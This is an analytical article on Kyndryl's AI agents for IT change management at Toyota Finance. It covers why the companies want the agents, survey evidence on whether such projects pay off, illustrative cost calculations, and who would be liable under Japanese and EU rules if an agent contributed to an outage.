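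The lender could make one agent responsible for judging whether the change would harm customers, and let it open any document and send the request back. For a single patch, it may be simpler to have one agent do the whole analysis.

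## Why do the companies want this, and do such projects pay off?

Toyota Finance probably wants AI agents because experienced IT engineers are scarce in Japan and the company's systems are getting harder to change safely. Kyndryl can earn more from its contracts if the same work takes fewer hours. Evidence on whether such projects pay off is mixed. In the most relevant survey, 28% of AI uses in IT operations fully met expectations for returns, and 20% failed outright.

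### Toyota Finance's likely reasons

Toyota Finance has said very little about why it wants agents in its IT operations, so outsiders have to infer most of its reasons.

The most obvious reason is the shortage of IT staff. In 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry estimated that by 2030 the country would be short of about 450,000 IT workers if demand grew moderately, about 160,000 if it grew slowly and about 790,000 if it grew fast. These estimates predate language models that can write code. In 2025 the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, reported that about 85% of Japanese companies lacked enough people for digital projects. Those people don't necessarily do IT operations work, but companies recruit for both partly from the same pool.

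Retirement makes the shortage worse. The ministry warned in 2018 that by 2025 about 60% of companies could be running core systems more than 20 years old, while the people who understood them were leaving. Toyota Finance opened in 1989, so some of its systems may be that old, though it doesn't publish their age.

Such engineers are hard to replace. Xerxes Cooper, Kyndryl's head of delivery, told Business Standard that people used to say it took ten years to become skilled in IMS, an IBM database system for mainframes. Mainframes are large central computers that many banks still use. Cooper claims AI can cut the training time to "a fraction" but gives no measurement.

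Toyota Finance's systems are probably also becoming more complex. Its board had agreed to absorb Daihatsu Credit on 1 October 2026, and a merger usually means connecting two sets of systems or moving customers from one to the other. Ten systems have 45 possible pairs that could depend on each other, and 20 systems have 190. Somebody has to know which pairs are connected, even though most are not.

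All three pressures fit the work the companies chose. Change management, impact analysis and infrastructure design rely heavily on experience, so they suffer early when experienced people leave. The pressures explain why Toyota Finance would want help, but only partly why it would choose agents, because they would also justify better scripts, more training or a simpler set of systems.

Another part of the Toyota group has been more open about its reasons. Deloitte interviewed Jason Ballard, a Toyota vice president for digital innovations, in September 2025. Ballard's team was adding agents to a command centre for its IT systems, where they monitored and managed uptime, the share of time that systems are working. The team expected the agents to monitor costs later. Ballard said the aim was to serve customers and staff better, and that the team wasn't adding agents "because it's exciting".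 Ballard doesn't speak for Toyota Finance, but the project there isn't the Toyota group's first use of agents in IT operations.

### An earlier AI project with a published result

According to IBM's *Realizing enhanced business efficiency through generative AI*, Toyota Finance used AI in its earlier work with IBM partly because ordinary digital tools had struggled with work that needed complex decisions. Its call centres also put great effort into writing answers to common questions, and experienced people were hard to find. These reasons concern office work, but the lack of experienced staff probably affects IT operations too.

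The two companies built a sandbox, a separate environment for trying out software, and launched six generative AI projects in it. One checks marketing messages to credit-card members against legal rules, such as Japan's law on misleading offers. Staff have used it since November 2024. Another drafts answers to questions from car dealers, and Toyota Finance hoped to start using it in February 2025.

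IBM reports that the first tool cut the time spent checking emails and app notifications by 10%, and that accuracy and quality improved. It doesn't say how much they improved or how many messages staff checked. It published the result before February 2025, so the figure covers at most three months of use. IBM sells the software, and it warns that its client examples only illustrate results that some customers "may have achieved".

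Even so, a small gain is believable here. Toyota Finance's later email project saved 69% of the time per inquiry, but its agent wrote drafts that employees would otherwise have written. A person who checks a marketing message still has to read it, whatever the software has found. Reviewing a change request is more like checking than drafting, so the 10% may be a better guide to the savings there.

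If the invented lender's reviewers spent as long on each change as the Royal Bank of Canada's do, 1,000 changes would take them about 667 hours. Saving 10% of that time would free up about 67 hours, less than two weeks of one person's work. If agents also wrote the change requests, they could save more time.

### What Kyndryl stands to gain

Many customers pay a fixed price for IT operations. The provider then keeps whatever it saves on labour, at least until the contract comes up for renewal. Suppose Kyndryl charged the invented lender ¥100 million a year, and agents reduced the labour needed by 10%:

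| ¥ million a year | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Price the lender pays | 100 | 100 |
| Labour | 70 | 63 |
| Running the agents | 0 | 2 |
| Other costs | 20 | 20 |
| Kyndryl's profit | 10 | 15 |

A 10% saving in labour raises the profit by half. At renewal, the lender could take the whole gain by demanding a price of ¥95 million. If the lender paid by the hour, the agents would reduce Kyndryl's revenue from the start, and Kyndryl would need to charge for them separately. The payment arrangement at Toyota Finance is not public.

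Small savings matter to Kyndryl because its profit margin is thin. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, it had revenue of $3.65 billion, 1.9% less than a year earlier, as Kovar reports. Its pre-tax income was $112 million, according to International Business Times' *Kyndryl Stock Rockets as Earnings Beat, Strong Signings and Reaffirmed Outlook* (2026). That is about three cents for every dollar of revenue. Cutting costs by 1% would have raised pre-tax income by $35 million, or almost a third.

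Kyndryl gets about 15% of its revenue from Japan. Sales there fell from $581 million to $555 million, while American sales rose by 9%. Some of the fall may come from exchange rates, since Kyndryl reports in dollars. But a well-known Japanese customer is useful to Kyndryl when its sales there are shrinking, even if the contract is small.

Investors are also watching for growth. Kyndryl's shares rose more than 26% the day after the results but were still about 50% lower than a year earlier. New business was more encouraging. Customers signed contracts worth $15.5 billion over 12 months, and signings rose 34% in the first half of the financial year. Consulting revenue grew 8.1% over 12 months but only 4.2% in the latest quarter, which Martin Schroeter, the chief executive, expects to be this year's low point. Helping customers introduce agents is largely consulting work, so projects like Toyota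 Finance's could both raise consulting revenue and reduce labour costs.

The November agreement with ServiceNow follows the same plan. Schroeter told analysts that the joint product would combine ServiceNow's AI workflows with Kyndryl's agents and the operational data in Kyndryl Bridge. Many companies already keep their change requests in ServiceNow's software, so agents could work in the same system as engineers. Kyndryl's announcement used the phrase "trusted autonomous operations", which implies far more than flagging risks. If customers buy the product, Kyndryl could run more systems without hiring proportionally more staff.

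### What happens to the engineers

Cooper is optimistic about engineers' prospects once agents take over the routine work, and expects that some employees will be able to compete for better-paid roles that were previously out of reach. Cooper emphasises the role of site reliability engineer, who looks after applications, servers and networks together and, after each job, asks what the team could do better.

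But if employees have to compete for those roles, some may not get one. The calculation above also depends on needing fewer hours of labour. Kyndryl could use the freed hours to serve new customers, and in Japan agents may do jobs it can't find people for. Otherwise, it would need fewer employees. Employees in India, where Kyndryl has one of its largest workforces and serves customers worldwide, may be affected more than those in Japan.

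Most managers who buy business software did not expect agents to replace workers soon. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory company, surveyed 360 managers responsible for business applications in May and June 2025, at organisations with at least 250 employees. Three quarters were testing, introducing or already using some kind of agent. IDM's *Governance Gaps Stall AI Agent Adoption* reports that 29% at least somewhat agreed that agents would replace workers within two to four years, and only 7% strongly agreed. Max Goss, the Gartner analyst, called these figures significant for a technology so new. The survey is now a year and a half old, agents have improved a great deal since then, and the managers' own jobs were not the ones at risk.

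A problem that will develop more slowly is how junior engineers will learn. In the first example, the engineer had worked on the debit job through a dozen month-ends and so knew that it could run late. If agents take over routine jobs, fewer people will gain that experience, and companies will have fewer reviewers who can spot what an agent missed. Cooper would presumably answer that AI also speeds up training. That may work for knowledge somebody has written down, but people knew about the late debit job mostly from memory.

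### Dependence on one supplier

To make the agents useful, Kyndryl will have to learn Toyota Finance's rules, runbooks and exceptions and build them into its own software. In the project with the unnamed manufacturer, some of that knowledge came from Kyndryl's engineers and had never been written down. A customer that later changed supplier might have to rebuild the agents and test them again. That would weaken the customer's position at renewal and make it easier for Kyndryl to keep the ¥5 million in the example.

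Kyndryl could answer that customers already depend on it. Knowledge in the heads of a provider's engineers is even harder to hand over than written instructions. Schroeter has also previewed a product meant to let customers keep control of their data and their choice of platform. IDM reports that Gartner advises companies to plan for agents without tying themselves to one platform.

Toyota Finance already has some protection against becoming dependent on Kyndryl. It has used IBM and UiPath for other AI projects, and Toyota Systems has thousands of employees who could learn how the agents work. It could protect itself further by owning the coded rules, the agents' instructions and the test cases, in formats that other software can read. But using several suppliers means that somebody has to oversee several kinds of agent.

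### How many projects reach production?

Dina compares the Toyota Finance project with two figures that Swami Sivasubramanian, who leads AWS's work on agents, gave at a conference in Amsterdam in September. Sivasubramanian said that almost 90% of the agent prototypes Amazon's teams built never reached production. He also cited analysts' estimate that 17% of organisations had successfully deployed agents.

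The 17% probably comes from Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, which reports that 17% of organisations "have deployed AI agents to date". The word "successful" seems to have been added later. Gartner's figure measures deployment, so it may include agents that hardly anybody uses.

The two figures also count different things. A company that builds ten prototypes and puts one into use has a 90% failure rate by Amazon's measure, but is among Gartner's 17%. A 90% failure rate may also be reasonable, because engineers build prototypes partly to find out which ideas to drop. If each prototype costs ¥1 million and the one put into use saves ¥20 million, the company is still ¥10 million ahead.

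AWS has an interest in the gap between prototypes and production because it sells products for closing it. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) reports the executives' argument that companies put agents into production when they can prove that the agents are trustworthy. One of the five reasons Sivasubramanian gave for why projects fail was that companies think about governance too late. Kyndryl makes nearly the same argument for policy as code. The argument may well be right, but both companies profit if customers believe it.

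Results from other surveys vary widely. Loyola University Chicago cites figures showing that 79% of organisations are adopting agents in some form and 11% are running them in production. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, surveyed 685 chief information officers, and two thirds said they each had more than 50 agents in production, according to Dina. Page (2026) reports in *Australian AI readiness drops* that 84% of companies worldwide in Kyndryl's latest survey were using AI in their work beyond pilot projects.

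These numbers can't all measure the same thing. Kyndryl's question covered any AI, including a tool that summarises documents. Dataiku's respondents may have counted every small assistant that staff had built, and may have come from companies already keen on AI. The surveys were also months apart, which may explain some of the gap. The Amazon figure is the most useful comparison for Toyota Finance because it measures what happened to specific projects. However, nobody outside Amazon knows how many prototypes it covers or what they were for.

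### How many of them pay off?

Kyndryl (2026) announced in November that 64% of organisations in its survey were seeing returns on their AI investments, ten percentage points more than in 2025. The figure was 65% in Australia and 56% in Germany, according to Page and Kyndryl's German release, *KI auf Erfolgskurs, Unternehmen im Stresstest* (2026).

The closest evidence to Toyota Finance's project comes from Gartner (2026). In November and December 2025, it surveyed 782 leaders of infrastructure and operations, the departments that do this kind of work. It reports results for individual uses of AI, so a leader with one success and three failures isn't counted as a success overall.

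| Finding | Who answered | What it measures | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 90% of prototypes never reached production (AWS, reported by Dina) | No survey: Amazon's own teams | Whether a prototype went into use | AWS sells tools for putting agents into production |
| 17% of organisations had deployed agents (Gartner) | Technology executives in an annual survey | Deployment, whatever the result | Gartner sells research and advice |
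| 72% couldn't consistently confirm that agents delivered what was intended (Dataiku, reported by Dina) | 685 chief information officers | Ability to check results | Dataiku sells software for managing AI |
| 64% saw returns (Kyndryl) | 3,700 senior business leaders in 21 countries | Returns on AI investments of any kind | Kyndryl sells AI services and consulting |
| 28% of uses fully succeeded and 20% failed (Gartner) | 782 infrastructure and operations leaders | Whether each use met expectations for returns | Gartner sells research and advice |

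The 64% is weak evidence about agents in IT operations. It covers all AI investments, so a company could answer yes because of one profitable chatbot. The leaders who answered may also have approved the spending themselves, and many companies don't measure their returns carefully. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock says that 40% of chief information officers can't point to the value they get from AI, and that most companies have no suitable way to measure it, according to The National CIO Review's *Gartner*. Dataiku's 72% suggests the same problem with agents.

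Kyndryl has used both the good and the bad results of its surveys to sell. In April it promoted Agentic Service Management with the finding that nearly half of organisations got no meaningful return, as Tech Newsday reported. By November the headline was that returns were rising but companies were less ready for risks, with the average share of leaders who felt ready down ten points to 23%. Rising returns make AI look worth buying, and falling readiness makes help from a company like Kyndryl look necessary. In the same survey, 28% had seen an AI investment fail and 25% had cancelled a major project, though Page's article doesn't make clear whether these figures are global or Australian.

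Gartner, which doesn't sell agents, based its 28% figure on answers from people who run IT operations. Another 52% of uses neither fully succeeded nor failed outright, so some of the 72% that fell short of full success may still have been useful. Success was also judged against expectations. Many leaders whose projects failed had assumed that AI would quickly automate complex tasks or cut costs, so a modest benefit would have disappointed them.

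The survey also suggests which kinds of project do well. Failures were most common in automatic repair, in infrastructure meant to fix itself, and in agents that manage workflows within and between systems. Successes were most common in IT service management, where 53% of leaders reported them, and in cloud operations. Change management is normally part of IT service management. If Toyota Finance's agents mainly advise on changes, they therefore belong with the more successful group. If Kyndryl later lets them carry out the changes, they will move towards the group that most often fails. (The successes may be mostly help-desk assistants, however, which is much easier work than impact analysis.)

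Among leaders who had seen setbacks, 38% blamed poor or missing data, and the same share reported continuing skills gaps. Both problems could affect Toyota Finance. An out-of-date runbook would give the agents poor data, and a company that brings in agents because it lacks experienced engineers already has a skills gap. In Toyota Finance's favour, the agents are meant to use its existing rules and schedules, and Gartner found that successful leaders tended to build AI into existing work instead of running it as a side project.

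A later Gartner survey looks more encouraging, though its main figure may be inflated. Gartner (2026) reported in September that "high performers" saw positive returns on 81% of their AI projects. TechInformed gives the sample as 1,303 people at organisations with revenue of at least $50 million. Gartner defines high performers partly as companies that track returns and stop weak projects. Suppose a company starts ten projects, six of which make money, and cancels three of the other four. Six of the remaining seven, or 86%, are profitable, although only 60% of the original ten were. If Gartner left out cancelled projects, this effect explains some of the 81%. Stopping weak projects is still sensible because it saves money.

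Surveys of this kind can't show what would have happened without AI. That would take a comparison between similar teams with and without agents, and no independent comparison seems to exist for agents that review IT changes.

### Why an agent in production can still lose money

An agent in production pays off only if its benefits exceed the cost of building and running it, checking its output and keeping its information up to date. As the earlier example of 1,000 changes shows, the benefits and costs can be close.

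If the agent is as useful as Toyota Finance's message checker, it saves reviewers 67 hours a year. Following up its 114 warnings takes 38 hours, which leaves a net saving of 29. At ¥8,000 an hour, that is worth about ¥230,000 a year, far less than most agents would cost to maintain.

Nearly all the benefit must therefore come from preventing incidents. Engineers working alone caught 12 of the 20 harmful changes. With the agent they caught about 18 if they stayed careful, and about 16 if they came to trust it too much. If each incident costs the lender ¥2 million and the agent costs ¥10 million a year, the result is:

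| | Extra incidents prevented | Value | Result after the agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers stay careful | 6 | ¥12 million | Gain of about ¥2 million |
| Reviewers rely on the agent | 4 | ¥8 million | Loss of about ¥2 million |

The agent is in production and performs equally well in both cases. The lender would struggle to tell the cases apart from its records, because prevented incidents don't appear in them. At ¥10 million per incident, the agent would easily pay for itself in either case, which makes agents more attractive for card payments and direct debits than for an internal phone directory.

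Costs can also rise after launch. Companies usually pay for language models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, so an agent that reads more runbooks costs more. Graeme Beardsell, who runs Kyndryl in Australia and New Zealand, told Page that companies need to manage their token use to avoid unexpected bills as they expand.

A company also has to be willing to switch off an agent that isn't useful enough to keep running. In Dataiku's survey, nearly half of the chief information officers had retired more than 20 agents during the year. That could mean the agents failed, or that the companies were checking them properly. Dataiku's chief executive took the gloomier view that almost nobody is able to retire an agent. Under a fixed-price contract, the customer and supplier may also disagree about when to retire one. An agent that saves Kyndryl labour but prevents no incidents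 would be profitable for Kyndryl and nearly worthless to Toyota Finance, unless the saving led to a lower price.

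## Who is answerable if an agent contributes to a failure?

If an AI agent's mistake stopped Toyota Finance's cards from working, Toyota Finance would answer to regulators and customers, even if another company had built the agent or approved the change. How much it could recover from Toyota Systems, Kyndryl or the supplier of the language model would depend on contracts that the companies haven't published. Japan has issued a lot of guidance on AI, but little of it is binding. The duties that matter most here apply to any computer failure.

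### A server that nobody seemed to need

Suppose engineers want to switch off an old server at Toyota Finance. The card-approval system still uses the server to find other machines on the network, but the configuration database shows nothing that relies on it, so the engineers plan the work for a Saturday afternoon. One runbook mentions the dependency but calls the server by an earlier name. The agent doesn't match the earlier name to the server and reports no conflicts, and an engineer at Toyota Systems approves the change. Card payments fail from 14:00 until 17:00, when someone switches the server back on.

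At Toyota Finance's average rate of card spending, customers would have tried to buy about ¥2.4 billion of goods in those three hours. Most would have paid in cash or with another card.

Each company could blame another. The language model failed to link the two names, but Kyndryl could have designed the agent to look up old names. The engineer at Toyota Systems could have opened the runbook. Toyota Finance let the others work with an inaccurate configuration database, although one of them may have been responsible for updating it. A log of the agent's actions would help show which documents it opened, but not who had promised to prevent the mistake.

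### The duties that bind Toyota Finance

Toyota Finance is a non-bank lender with more than one regulator. Its 2025 securities report lists the main laws that bind it: the Money Lending Business Act, the Installment Sales Act, the privacy law and two laws that limit interest rates. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry enforces the Installment Sales Act, which covers credit cards and car credit. The Financial Services Agency, Japan's main financial regulator, oversees money lending. The failed card purchases would mainly concern the ministry, but the agency would also have an interest if cash advances stopped.

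Both the lending and instalment laws require a company to make sure its contractors do outsourced work properly, but neither specifies how to review a change to a server. Under the Financial Services Agency's more detailed supervisory guidelines for money lenders, managers should treat system failures as a business risk, supervise contractors and report serious failures promptly. The guidelines aren't law, but a lender that falls well short of them may receive a binding business improvement order. Under either law, the authorities can cancel a company's registration in serious cases.

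Privacy law adds a duty if the agents handle customers' data. Experts at a 2025 Financial Services Agency forum explained that a company that enters personal data into an AI provider's service normally has to supervise the provider as a contractor. The company should also check that the provider won't use the data for training unless the company instructs it to. Incident tickets and system logs sometimes contain personal data, though runbooks may not.

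The Economic Security Promotion Act could also require government review of the outsourcing itself. Under the Act, the government designates companies whose services the country depends on. These companies must notify the responsible minister before they outsource important maintenance of critical equipment, according to a 2025 Cabinet Office leaflet. The notification also covers subcontractors, including their officers, larger shareholders and where they will do the work. The review normally takes 30 days, and the minister can order changes.

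For card companies, the thresholds are 10 million card contracts and ¥4 trillion of credit a year, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. A company must meet both. The Cabinet Office's list from February 2024 names seven card companies, and Toyota Finance isn't among them. Its customers spent about ¥7.2 trillion in the year to March 2024, so it presumably had too few contracts. It may have joined the list since then. (Toyota Finance's statement that the state classes credit as critical infrastructure is about the industry as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether this law covers the company.)

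If the government has designated Toyota Finance, Kyndryl's work could require a notification, but only if it counts as important maintenance of critical equipment. An agent that can restart the card-approval system would be much more likely to meet that description than one that only reads runbooks.

### What the AI guidance adds

The Financial Services Agency's *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026), a discussion paper on AI in finance, sets no specific requirements but explains that existing laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. Toyota Finance therefore couldn't excuse the outage on the grounds that the agent had found no conflicts.

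The agency also wants companies to use AI. It warns of the "risk of not taking on the challenge" and promises to deal with problems through dialogue, so that companies don't become too cautious. It argues that nobody should expect AI to always be right, since people make mistakes too. One missed dependency alone would therefore probably not count against Toyota Finance. Regulators would care more about whether it had tested the agent and prepared for its mistakes.

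Financial companies told the agency that it was hard to divide responsibility. Of the 130 that answered its 2024 survey, more than 40% called choosing the right outside supplier a problem. One company said that different firms may design, program and maintain a single product, so the customer has to settle each firm's responsibilities separately. Another warned that generative AI is hard to verify, which makes it difficult to find the cause of an incident and decide who is responsible. It feared that a large incident would cause great confusion.

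Model suppliers make this harder by updating their models often. An agent that recognises old server names when Kyndryl tests it in April might miss them in June, after the model has been updated. Toyota Finance would need to know who has to repeat the tests after an update. The agency describes one company that is building a platform to track its agents' performance, costs, permissions and place in a central register, which could help.

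The agency has also clarified how existing rules apply to AI. 山下 and 佐藤 (2026), two of its officials, describe securities firms that were unsure whether they could share confidential information with an IT subsidiary building AI for them. The revised paper confirms that an existing exception for maintaining computer systems covers this work. The rule concerns securities firms, so it doesn't directly help Toyota Finance, but many financial groups have an IT company like Toyota Systems.

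The government's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in April 2024, are also voluntary. They divide companies into AI developers, AI providers and business users. In the server example, the model supplier would be the developer and Kyndryl the provider. Toyota Finance would be a business user, and Toyota Systems could be a user, a provider or both. The guidelines give each group recommendations, such as testing a system or using it as intended, but they don't determine who pays for a failure.

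Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, is binding but places few duties on companies. Its main purpose is to promote AI research and use. Companies that use AI must cooperate with government measures, and the government can investigate and give advice when AI has harmed people's rights. The law has no fines, and it doesn't require anyone to test an agent before using it on a lender's systems.

The security standards from the Center for Financial Industry Information Systems (FISC), an industry body, are more practical. They cover how companies run computer systems and control contractors. The standards are voluntary, but regulators and auditors use them to judge whether a company's precautions were reasonable, so Toyota Finance could more easily defend its use of agents if it had followed them.

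### How regulators handled Mizuho's failures

In 2021 Mizuho Bank, one of Japan's largest banks, had eight system failures in eight months, none caused by AI. The first resulted from a change-management mistake like those in the earlier examples. The bank moved data between systems on 28 February, when month-end work made its computers especially busy. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions against Mizuho Bank, Ltd. and Mizuho Financial Group, Inc* (2021), the bank hadn't sufficiently considered the risk of that timing. Many cash machines stopped working and kept customers' cards and passbooks. In all, 70% of the machines shut down, according to FinTech Futures' *Resignations and regulatory orders at Mizuho in wake of IT failures*.

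In June, Mizuho published measures to prevent further failures, but four more followed in August and September. On 20 August, counter services stopped at every branch for a time. In September, the Financial Services Agency (2021) began overseeing Mizuho's change management directly, ordering the bank to re-examine its planned system renewals and updates.

The main orders, issued on 26 November, required Mizuho Bank and its parent company to write improvement plans, identify which managers were responsible, and report progress every three months. The plans had to cover governance and corporate culture as well as technical measures. The Ministry of Finance issued a separate order to the bank on the same day, according to Mizuho Financial Group's *Regarding administrative actions by the Financial Services Agency and Ministry of Finance* (2021). The bank had also struggled to comply with sanctions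 rules while recovering from the September failure.

The Financial Services Agency blamed the leadership more than the staff who had moved the data. Managers had assumed the bank's new core system was stable. They reassigned the people needed to run it and cut maintenance spending without listening enough to the IT department. The board hadn't properly discussed how the staff cuts would affect system risk. An audit committee accepted a report that nothing needed improvement, without asking for further investigation.

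The orders mention contractors mainly as companies that the bank had failed to control. The agency didn't accept outsourcing as an excuse, and it issued no orders to the contractors. It also criticised employees' habit of keeping quiet about problems and doing only what they were told.

The group's chief executive, Tatsufumi Sakai, and another senior executive announced they would step down, and Mizuho imposed further penalties on executives. Another failure affected money transfers on 30 December. At a press conference in January, an official called the repeated failures regrettable and told the bank to act with "a strong sense of crisis" (Financial Services Agency, 2022).

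Toyota Finance would probably not face anything as severe after one three-hour outage. Mizuho had many failures in a short time, after major ones in 2002 and 2011. It is also a bank, so the orders came under the Banking Act, which doesn't apply to Toyota Finance. The ministry that oversees cards might handle a case differently.

The case is still a useful guide to the questions regulators might ask. Suppose Toyota Finance's agents performed well for a year and managers then moved half of the experienced reviewers to other work. If the agents later missed the old server, regulators could ask why managers thought the remaining reviewers were enough. The investigation might then focus more on the managers who decided on the staffing than on the engineer who approved the change.

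### Who would pay?

Customers would normally complain to Toyota Finance, because their contracts are with Toyota Finance and not with Kyndryl or the model supplier. For example, *TOYOTA TS CUBIC Pay会員規約* (2024), Toyota Finance's terms for a smartphone card, states that Toyota Motor and Toyota Finance issue the card together but that Toyota Finance runs the card business.

Customers harmed by a failure might not receive much compensation. In its terms for 3D Secure, which checks a cardholder's identity during online purchases, Toyota Finance (2025) promises a reasonable but not perfect system. It accepts no liability for failures that aren't its fault, and covers only ordinary losses for those that are, unless it acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A customer who missed a profitable deal because a payment failed would therefore usually get nothing for the lost profit. These terms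 cover only one service, but they show how a card company can limit what it owes.

Toyota Finance would struggle to deny fault for the outage if it had hired the companies that approved and carried out the change. Customers could also sue Kyndryl or the model supplier for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company's carelessness caused their loss. Japan's product liability law doesn't require proof of negligence, but it covers physical goods and so wouldn't normally apply to a language model.

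Toyota Finance itself would lose little card income. Its card business earned ¥66 billion on ¥7.2 trillion of spending in the year to March 2025, or about 0.9%. If customers abandoned all ¥2.4 billion of purchases, it would lose about ¥22 million. Repairs, complaints and damage to its reputation could cost more.

Toyota Finance could try to recover these costs from its suppliers. It isn't public whether it has a contract with Kyndryl or pays Toyota Systems, which then pays Kyndryl. In the second case, it would probably have to claim against Toyota Systems first, and the Toyota group would still bear any costs that Toyota Systems couldn't recover from Kyndryl.

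| | To regulators | To customers | Under contract (likely terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Finance | The outage and its control of contractors | Losses that its card terms don't exclude | The accuracy of the rules and records it supplied |
| Toyota Systems | Its part in the outage, mainly through Toyota Finance | Little, unless they prove negligence | Its engineer's approval, and the configuration database if it maintains it |
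| Kyndryl | Its part in the outage, mainly through Toyota Finance | Little, unless they prove negligence | The agent's design and testing |
| Model supplier | Probably nothing directly | Little, unless they prove negligence | Keeping the model available, but probably not the accuracy of its answers |

The last column is an informed guess. In an IT contract, the supplier can promise either a result or only reasonable care. If Kyndryl had promised that the agent would find every recorded dependency, missing the runbook would be a breach. If it had promised only to build and run the agent with professional care, Toyota Finance would have to show that a careful supplier would have tested for old server names.

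IT contracts also commonly cap what a supplier has to pay, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the invented lender from the earlier sections pays Kyndryl ¥100 million a year, Kyndryl pays the model supplier ¥2 million a year, and both contracts set the cap at a year's fees. If a wrong answer from the model causes a failure that costs the lender ¥300 million, the lender can recover at most ¥100 million from Kyndryl, which can recover at most ¥2 million from the model supplier. That leaves the lender with ¥200 million of the loss, Kyndryl with ¥98 million, and the model supplier with ¥2 million, which is less than 1%.

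The lender could negotiate a higher cap, but Kyndryl would probably charge more. The lender could also make Kyndryl responsible for testing each new version of the model and require it to hand over the agent's logs after an incident. Without the logs, the lender would struggle to prove that the agent had missed anything.

### Would European rules be stricter?

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" AI, such as keeping logs and having people oversee the system. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and Dina notes that the Toyota Finance project wouldn't obviously fall under them. The Act generally wouldn't apply to agents used only on a Japanese lender's systems, and the high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to the same work in Europe either.

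Under the Act, whether an AI system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. The list of high-risk uses includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, so a system that decided who could have a car loan would normally be covered. Checking whether a server is safe to switch off isn't on the list. The closest entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. The Act's example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which is quite different from an agent that reviews change requests.

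The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, would matter more to a European bank or payment company. It covers IT risk, serious incidents and outsourcing, whether or not AI is involved. A company that hires an IT supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations under the act.
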